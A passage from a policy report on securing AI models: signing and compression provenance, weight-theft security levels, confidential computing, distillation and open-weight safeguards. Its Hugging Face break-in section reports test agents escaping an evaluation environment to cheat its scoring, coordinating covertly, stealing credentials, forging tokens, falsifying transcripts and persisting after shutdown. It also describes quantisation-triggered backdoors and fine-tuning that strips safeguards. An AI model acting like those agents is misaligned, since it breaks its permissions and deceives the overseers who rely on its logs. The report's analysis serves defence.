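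Automatic signing at upload protects the model from that point on. It cannot detect changes made between training and upload, so developers of important models should sign as soon as training ends.

### Stolen keys and misleading names

Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign anything in the developer's name until the developer finds out and tells users to stop trusting the key. A developer who loses the key has to ask users to accept a new one, and an impostor could send the same request.

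Sigstore avoids both problems by using a new key for each signing, but a thief can instead target the account that the developer logs in with. Such credentials do leak. In July 2026 an AI agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to change content on the hub, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in described below. A thief who signs through Sigstore leaves an entry in the public log that the real owner can see. The entry is of little use unless someone checks the log, and the signing tool's PyPI page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises developers to monitor it for unexpected uses of their identity.

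An attacker who controls a name the bank trusts may not need to steal anything. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation account under a company's name. Employees assumed the account was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the owner, the researcher could read and change all of them. Abandoned names carry a similar risk if a hub lets someone else register them, because old download scripts may then fetch the new owner's files.

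Signatures prevent this kind of deception only if the bank knows whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign their own model. IBM tells users to require a particular IBM address and IBM's own login service, so another identity would fail the check. The bank should get the expected identity directly from the developer, since an attacker who controls the download page could change the instructions too.

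### A signed model compressed by someone else

Many users run files that the original developer never signed. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a hobbyist compresses the signed 80-gigabyte model to 24 gigabytes and uploads it as a single file. The bank wants to use this version because it runs on cheaper hardware.

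| Check | Result for the compressed file |
|---|---|
| Compare its hash with the developer's manifest | Fails, because the manifest lists only the original files |
| Check the developer's signature | Valid for the originals, but does not cover this file |
| Check the hobbyist's signature, if there is one | Passes, but does not show what the hobbyist made the file from |
| Repeat the compression and compare the hashes | Usually impossible from the published information |
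| Use the developer's test results | Not justified, because the testers examined different weights |

The bank would get the same five results whether the hobbyist had compressed the model honestly or had planted a backdoor in it.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have enough information to repeat the compression. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 that contained model files recorded everything needed. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148, but none fully described how the publisher had built the compression program, including the compiler, its settings and the type of processor. GGUF has no field for this information.

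These details matter because the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error for each small block of weights. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change which scale the program picks, so two honest people can compress the same model and get files with different hashes.

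Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories, all by one publisher. Following the published descriptions, they matched only one. After adding the right compiler setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model, they matched seven on a standard PC processor. They never reproduced the eighth, which came from an older version of the program. For most of the formats tested, one compiler setting made the results identical on two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. That setting was not the default as of September 2026.

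The publisher may also have used calibration data, which are statistics collected by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in one model. A publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics as well as the text.

Accepting any file that is close enough to the bank's own compressed version would leave room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, evenly spread edits could pass as normal variation between computers. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted change, too small for their statistical tests to flag, that caused a model to answer "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot. Checking a random sample of the file is also unreliable for catching small edits. If someone has altered one block in 100,000, a check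 of 1,000 random blocks has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

The hobbyist could restore most of the missing evidence by publishing a signed record that contains:

- the hashes of the original weights and the compressed file
- the precision used for each part of the model
- the calibration statistics, or a hash of them if they are available elsewhere
- the version of the compression program, its compiler settings and the type of processor
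- the tokenizer, chat template and other supporting files.

Anyone could then repeat the compression and record in a public log whether the result matched. The bank could rely on several such reports instead of repeating the compression itself. A match would show that the compressed file came from the weights the developer signed and that the hobbyist added nothing during compression.

It would not make the developer's test results apply to the compressed model. Liu and Tsai point to earlier research on models designed to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once compressed. Such a model could turn malicious even if the hobbyist compressed it honestly and every hash matched. The bank therefore has to test the compressed version itself, or use one that the developer has compressed, tested and signed. It could also compress the signed original on its own computers. It would then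 not have to trust the hobbyist, but it would still need to run new tests.

### Fine-tuned and merged models

Further training, or fine-tuning, is usually harder to reproduce than compression. It often runs on many graphics chips, and small differences in the order of their calculations can change the final weights. If the bank cannot reproduce the training, it has to trust the signer's description of it, unless special hardware has certified which program ran on which data. Sharif's draft proposes a signed chain that would cover training, fine-tuning, compression and use. A merged model would need such a chain for each model it combines.

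Most public models lack even an unsigned statement of their origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6 per cent named a base model and 7.1 per cent named a training dataset. Some of the others presumably have no base model because they were trained from scratch. But when a modified model lacks this information, neither the bank nor the hub can easily tell which earlier signatures and tests might be relevant.

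### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the break-in of July 2026, AI agents gained extensive access to the largest public source of models. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat.

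On 11 July, according to OpenAI, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own files, including credentials. Agents later ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server, they had administrative access to several clusters of machines. They also downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

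The agents probably did not alter any public models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and that its software packages were clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, summarises the company's fuller account of 27 July, which found that no unauthorised code change or package had shipped. None of these accounts lists model files among the material the agents took.

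This evidence is limited to the logs investigators have, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated on OpenAI's side. The agents had stolen credentials that allowed them to change files, and they did modify one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although nobody merged or released the change. Because the agents had such broad access, model files could also have been exposed without being copied.

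Signatures from the original developers would have let users check their downloads without relying on Hugging Face's logs. Signatures that depend on the hub's login system, as in the Kaggle prototype, might have been less useful. During the attack, an agent used secret signing material from Hugging Face to forge an access token and download a private file. An attacker with similar control over a hub's login system might be able to sign models in any user's name. IBM avoids this risk by using its own login service to sign Granite.

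Agents also attacked a distribution point inside OpenAI, a server that kept copies of software packages and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. OpenAI reports that agents got the server to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did. A machine that checked the image against a known hash would have rejected the substitute. If a bank keeps downloaded models on an internal server for its staff, the same check would catch a substituted model.

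### Updates and recall

A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer within a day, or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a developer releases a model for download, it can remove the files from the hub and publish a warning, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Those copies will keep working, and their signatures will remain valid because the files are unchanged.

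An attacker can give the bank an old version with a known weakness, and the bank's software would still find a genuine signature from the right developer. To prevent this, the developer could publish a signed list of current and withdrawn versions, which the bank's software would check each time it loads a model. The list needs an expiry date, or the attacker could supply an old list along with the old model. The check protects users who want to stay up to date, but anyone can turn it off.

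Withdrawing a model can be difficult even within one company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible and locked down their weights. Six days later it found another version still running. OpenAI controlled all the computers involved and was looking for copies, whereas the developer of a public model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it.

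Modified copies make recall harder still. If a developer discovers a backdoor in a base model, a hub can warn users of a fine-tuned version only if it knows the version came from that base. Signed records of origin would let the hub find these versions and notify their publishers. The bank can prepare by listing where it runs each model and the hash of every file, and by keeping an earlier version that it has tested and can switch back to. If the developer has withdrawn that earlier version too, the bank will have to take its assistant offline until it has tested a replacement.

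## Keeping weights and capabilities in authorised hands

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it must decide before release how much control to keep. It can keep the weights and only answer requests, or give customers a copy. Signing a model does not help the developer keep control of the weights, because a stolen copy still passes every integrity check.

### Four forms of release

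| Form of release | What can leak | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for anyone | Answers, which a rival can train on; customers' credentials; the weights, if someone breaks into the developer | Everything except answers already given |
| Hosted access for screened customers | The same, but the credentials open a more capable or less restricted model | Any customer's access |
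| Encrypted weights on a customer's machines | The weights, if someone defeats the hardware protection | Future decryption keys, but not a copy someone has already decrypted |
| Open weights | The developer has already given the weights away | The official download page and support |

With hosted access, the developer can block an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But the bank has to send its customers' data to another company's computers, and its assistant stops whenever that company's service does. The weights stay with the developer, although answers can reveal a little about them. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues worked out one complete layer of each of two small OpenAI models by querying the API, for under $20.

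A bank that is not allowed to send its data outside the organisation can use the third or fourth form. Encrypted weights let it run a closed model locally, if the developer trusts the hardware.

### RAND's five security levels

Keeping the weights in-house helps only if nobody steals them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the most capable attacker a developer could probably keep out.

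| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

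*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the work it summarises, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. Many of the recommended defences leave fewer places where a thief could find the weights. The developer keeps fewer copies, lets fewer people read them, and gives everyone else a narrow, monitored way to use the model. Not all developers had done this when FAR.AI published the talk *Security*. Its speaker noted that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

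Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a developer's secure network makes them slower to steal. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte, even using the whole allowance. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, this would fall to about three days. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data with the protections it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

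Such limits do not protect know-how, because an employee can give away a training method in a short conversation. A rival with enough computing power could use stolen know-how to train a comparable model without access to the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate set of five security levels for techniques and design knowledge, and lists 44 kinds of attack.

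In 2024, no developer could meet Security Level 5 (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

### What developers report about their own security

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk could only estimate the developers' levels, because nobody states them publicly. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" could exclude the states that SL4 and SL5 address. Anthropic also says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

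According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own commitment is vaguer. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version omits sensitive details, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic has met the goal.

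The roadmap also shows why SL5 is difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it had put off the matching physical security. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights.

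OpenAI describes its practices in two documents, the older Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers models under the EU AI Act. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a customer has to check which document a promise comes from.

RAND's table of attackers does not include a developer's own AI agents, which attacked servers inside OpenAI during the July 2026 break-in. An agent with a researcher's permissions starts with an insider's access and can work much faster. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

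### Encrypted weights on a customer's machines

Ordinary encryption protects a file on disk or in transit, but a computer must decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and encrypts whatever that area writes to memory. It can also prove to an outsider what is running there, a process called attestation.

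Suppose the developer of a closed model lets the bank run it this way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the bank and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.
2. The bank's machine starts the developer's program in the protected area. The processor computes a hash of the program and its settings.
3. The key server sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number and the hash, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
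4. The key server checks the signature, compares the hash with its list of approved programs, and rejects processors with outdated security software. It checks the graphics chip in a similar way.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read. The program then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The bank's data stay on its premises and the developer's weights stay unreadable. If the bank stops paying, or the developer finds a dangerous flaw, the key server can refuse the next request for a key, but a machine that is already running keeps working unless its program has to renew permission every few hours. The developer also has to trust its own program, because attestation would not detect a bug that lets a user read the program's memory.

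This protection slows language models only modestly. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, typical queries ran less than 10 per cent slower, and the largest models hardly slowed at all. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip. Nvidia measured this link at about four gigabytes a second with encryption, so loading an 80-gigabyte model takes about 20 seconds instead of one or two. Once the weights are loaded, only short pieces of text cross the link. Nvidia advertises almost no slowdown for its later Blackwell chips.

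Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In autumn 2025 researchers published three: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device, which cost about $50, redirects the processor to the wrong encrypted data. WireTap and TEE.fail record encrypted traffic. The processors they targeted produce the same encrypted result whenever they write the same data to the same address, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover the secret key that signs attestation reports. TEE.fail did this on current server memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

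Someone with that signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected. The developer's server would then send the decryption key to a computer on which the attacker can read everything. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protection of Nvidia's graphics chips, because that protection relies on an accurate report from the main processor.

Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as out of scope for their products. That is reasonable in a guarded data centre, where confidential computing mainly protects against hackers and curious administrators, but much less so when the customer has the machine, because a dishonest customer or employee can open the case. An attacker with $1,000 of equipment belongs at SL1, the lowest of RAND's levels, if judged by budget alone, but these attacks require skill and physical access well beyond an amateur's.

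A standard could require sealed racks with tamper alarms and a key server that accepts only listed machines at known sites. A signing key stolen from a listed machine would still work until someone noticed the theft. For its most dangerous models, a developer would do better to keep the weights in its own data centres.

### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get the same help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to a hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code for flaws. The project began with a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more, each of which must meet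 Anthropic's security requirements. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) puts the new total at roughly 200.

Anthropic decides who qualifies. Executive Order 14409 gives the government a say in choosing the "trusted partners" for covered models. The order states no criteria for that choice, and the Federation of American Scientists objected to the omission.

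By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded fix.

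Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger. But defenders gain little from finding a flaw that nobody patches, and a list of thousands of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. Neither count shows how many of the flaws other tools would have found anyway. A better measure would be the number of serious flaws fixed before a comparable model became widely available.

Restricting the findings can also slow repairs. Anthropic later let partners share them with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

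OpenAI screens more people and is less selective. Its original *Trusted access for cyber* programme combined automatic monitoring with an invitation-only tier for security researchers who needed a more permissive model. In April 2026 the company planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). At the same time it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers got the model at first.

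According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work. OpenAI weighs these against the risk and does not approve everyone. Identity checks are reasonably objective, and they let in small security teams that would never become Glasswing partners. They are weaker evidence of intentions, because a criminal can have a genuine passport. OpenAI therefore depends more on monitoring what people do after it gives them access.

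Unscreened people can also gain access to a model restricted to screened users. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks they could use models including Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. If someone had stolen a copy of the weights, responding that quickly would not have stopped them from using the model.

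Each new partner adds another set of credentials to protect. If every partner had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its credentials in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss would be about 39 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. This growing risk is why Anthropic sets security requirements for new partners, and why a developer should be able to cut off one partner without affecting the rest.

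### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to predict them word by word. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the second model can learn methods as well as facts. Distillation itself is not illegal, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using answers to build competing models.

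Saved model answers can be reused. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

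On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes their advisory in detail. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using resellers, fraudulent accounts and shared subscriptions to get around regional restrictions. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

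Limits on each account do little against distillation campaigns that use many accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts an earlier MiniMax campaign at more than 13 million exchanges. Spread over 20,000 accounts and three months, that would be about seven exchanges per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. A developer has to connect the accounts through their payment details, timing or similar questions. Even then, a campaign may use several providers, and each developer sees only its own part, so the agencies want AI companies, cloud services and resellers to share information. They did not specify who would organise this or how the law would protect the companies taking part.

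China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, accuses Washington of protecting a monopoly, and objects to terms of use that exclude whole regions. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the foreign ministry's reply did not address any of the allegations against particular companies.

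The charge of double standards is partly fair. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits over their own training data. But Chinese developers publish many of their weights for anyone to use, whereas the agencies complained about companies that evaded access controls. The agencies' evidence against Beijing is weaker. They wrote that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

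People also disagree about how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from leading models are a good starting point for training a model to reason, but thinks people have overstated the effect.

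The dates partly support the doubters in one case. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The export controls in June had limited Fable 5's time on general sale to less than three weeks in total by then. Moonshot could have used its answers late in training, but hardly for most of it. The agencies also listed many earlier models as sources, so the timing does not show that distillation as a whole mattered little.

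### Defences against distillation

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how well a developer can protect a model from being copied by altering the model's answers. Jiang trained a smaller model on a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to 10,000 questions, applying one of nine defences to the answers each time. Rewording the answers had practically no effect. Replacing 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong answers lowered the smaller model's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but left its mathematics and programming scores about the same. Only removing the reasoning from the answers made a large difference. It cut the mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but did not protect programming ability. The attacker in these tests was naive and did not even filter out wrong answers.

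A capable rival would also continue training after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that alters the original model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. The defence worked immediately after distillation. They then trained the copy further by having it try many solutions to each problem and learn from the correct ones, and most of the defence's effect disappeared at low and moderate strength. Even at low strength, the defence made the original model 10 per cent worse at the task, which is probably more than paying customers would accept.

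Leading developers hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues found that a weak model could expand these summaries into approximate reasoning, which was about as useful as the original after reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning only to models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the effect on a leading model could differ. Withholding the summary too would reveal less, but it would make it harder for the bank to check how its assistant reached an answer.

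*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of a model's answers, because earlier research found that much of the gain from distillation comes from imitating style. Any such defence should have to pass a test that includes extra training.

The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. An attacker who knew about the downgrade would switch accounts. But a bank that sends 100,000 requests a day may look like a distiller, and it would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies wanted developers to tell safety researchers about such changes, which developers can do only if they can identify those researchers. A security standard could require developers to record every secret downgrade and let an outside auditor check how many of the affected customers were legitimate.

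### The dispute over open weights

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it on a small number of examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Users who have the weights can also run the model without filters, and the developer cannot see misuse or suspend them.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive retraining. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails or ruins the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses stronger simulated attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can get past defences against malicious retraining. Attackers can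 choose their own data and training settings, so a defence trained against one choice may fail against another.

Defences against tampering are hard to compare because each group of researchers has used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A standard that gave credit for tamper resistance would need a shared test like this and attackers who adapt to each defence.

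Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems more promising than teaching a model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than earlier defences had, and filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out, because a model needs much of it to write and repair software.

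A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the result with models already available and found that the release would add little danger. This is a sensible test to require for open weights, because it measures the capabilities an attacker would have after downloading them. The result can become outdated if someone finds a better way to retrain the model.

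Open release also has security benefits. Outside researchers need weights for much of the work on backdoors, including the work behind Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's recovery of a trigger. A bank with its own copy can keep customers' data in-house, stay on the same version and test the model without asking permission. It would not have lost its assistant when Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5. To get these benefits, a company needs staff who can secure and test the model, and many smaller companies have no such staff.

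Open-weight models also increase competition. Chinese open-weight models have undercut American prices for two years, according to The Next Web. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on them. If every bank depended on the same two or three hosted models, an attack on one would affect many banks at once. Popular open-weight models carry some of the same risk, because their users share any flaw.

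Much of the disagreement is about how much a new release adds to what people can already download. Attackers gain little from a model weaker than an existing open one, but they gain a lot, permanently, from the first open model with a dangerous ability. Keeping weights closed may only delay their access to such abilities. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Supporters of open weights can argue that such a short delay isn't worth the loss of scrutiny and competition. But seven months could be very valuable to the Glasswing partners if they used the time to install thousands of fixes.

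### The 2025 export rule on weights

The US government briefly had a rule specifically for exporting model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

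The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, much as the EU's Code of Practice later did. Each release of a more powerful open-weight model would therefore have left fewer models protected. Ordinary use through an API did not count as exporting the weights, so the rule would not have stopped distillation.

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the framework would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, it sent one company a confidential letter instead.

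## Proving compliance and enforcing it

A bank that buys access to a model sees very little of how the developer guards the weights or tests new versions. Someone else has to check, and someone needs the power to make the developer fix problems. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, with mixed results.

### Older security regimes in the United States

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 report for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied how the United States gets private organisations to follow security rules. They count seven sets of rules but list eight.

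| Rules | What they protect | Who runs them | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility standards (CFATS) | Sites with dangerous chemicals | Government | Nothing since 2023, when the law behind them expired |
| Grid standards (NERC CIP) | The electricity grid | Industry and government | Penalties, since a 2005 law |
| Nuclear regulation | Power plants | Government | Losing the licence to operate |
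| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information that contractors hold | Government | Losing clearance; prison for deliberate disclosure |
| Defence contract clause (DFARS) | Other sensitive defence information | Government | Losing contracts |
| FedRAMP | Federal data in commercial cloud services | Government | Losing permission to serve agencies |
| HIPAA | Health records | Government | Fines; prison in extreme cases; a place on a public list |
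| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Industry | Sanctions from the card industry |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that such a regime needs four elements: an organisation able to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Where one of these elements was weak, more organisations failed to comply.

To run a compliance regime, an organisation needs both legal power and enough staff. NERC, the electricity industry's own body, ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. NERC asked for legal backing and got it in 2005. HIPAA was legally binding from the start but had too few people to enforce it. Its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point 60 people covered more than a million organisations. If each of them had audited 50 organisations a year, auditing them all would have taken over 300 years.

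Requirements can prescribe a measure or an outcome. A rule requiring every chemical site to build a fence is easy to check but makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus. A rule to keep intruders away from the chemicals works for both sites, but an inspector then has to judge whether each site's plan is good enough. For AI models, a standard could prescribe hashes and access controls in detail, because they work the same way everywhere. For jailbreak resistance, it would be better to set an outcome, since any prescribed defence would soon be out of date. Outcome-based requirements need updating too, and the chemical programme went more than ten years without revising its cyber security guidance.

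The evidence on verification is the clearest. The Pentagon at first let contractors declare that they met its cyber security rules. When auditors visited a sample of contractors in 2019, they found basic failures, including a lack of multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. HIPAA auditors found similar problems when they stopped relying on self-assessment. Outside checks can also fail. Some scanning tools that verify compliance with the payment card rules missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses were certified.

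Enforcers rarely use their strongest powers. They usually give a violator a list of problems to fix and a deadline, and reserve penalties for serious or repeated failures. This is sensible if the aim is better security, but it works only if the violator believes it will eventually be penalized for not fixing the problems.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues apply these lessons in four designs. Under the strictest, Congress would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. A new institute in the Commerce Department would approve each developer's security plan, inspect its premises, try to break into its systems, and suspend its operations if necessary. The second would extend FedRAMP to require authorisation for developers who want federal customers, with stricter rules for more sensitive uses. In the third, an industry consortium would certify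 its members after outside audits. The fourth would have no compulsory standards, and the government would only help developers with intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
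| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings come from reasoning about each design. For example, compulsory standards score high on compliance because they would cover every developer of a high-risk model and the regulator could punish violations. The reasoning draws on the case studies, a review of published work, and 17 interviews from early 2025, relatively few of them with current employees of AI developers. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were to say which approach had worked best.

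The ranking of the options on security is more convincing than the individual ratings, some of which are open to challenge. HIPAA is compulsory too, and its auditors still found widespread violations, so the high rating for government standards depends on the regulator having enough staff. Industry certification gets the same rating on burden as self-regulation, although certified developers would have to pay for audits, run regular scans and report incidents.

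Mitch and colleagues think the choice between options depends mainly on how dangerous one believes advanced AI is. They noted in 2025 that there was little precedent for a security failure at a private AI developer harming society. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, but it showed that a security failure at one developer can compromise another company's servers.

### Self-declaration, audit and inspection

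Suppose a standard says that only approved staff may read a model's weights, and 500 accounts at the developer can do so. For a self-declaration, the developer's security chief compares the list of accounts with the approvals, removes any unapproved ones, and signs a statement. This is cheap and requires no outside access. If the statement is false, a court or regulator can act on it later. But the security chief works for the company that wants the certificate, and may not check carefully.

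An outside auditor would choose some accounts from the original log and ask for the approval behind each. If ten of the 500 accounts are unauthorised, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including any of them. Software could check all 500 against the approvals in seconds if the auditor can run it on complete records. The auditor should also talk to engineers without their managers present, because an engineer may know about a shared password that does not appear in any log.

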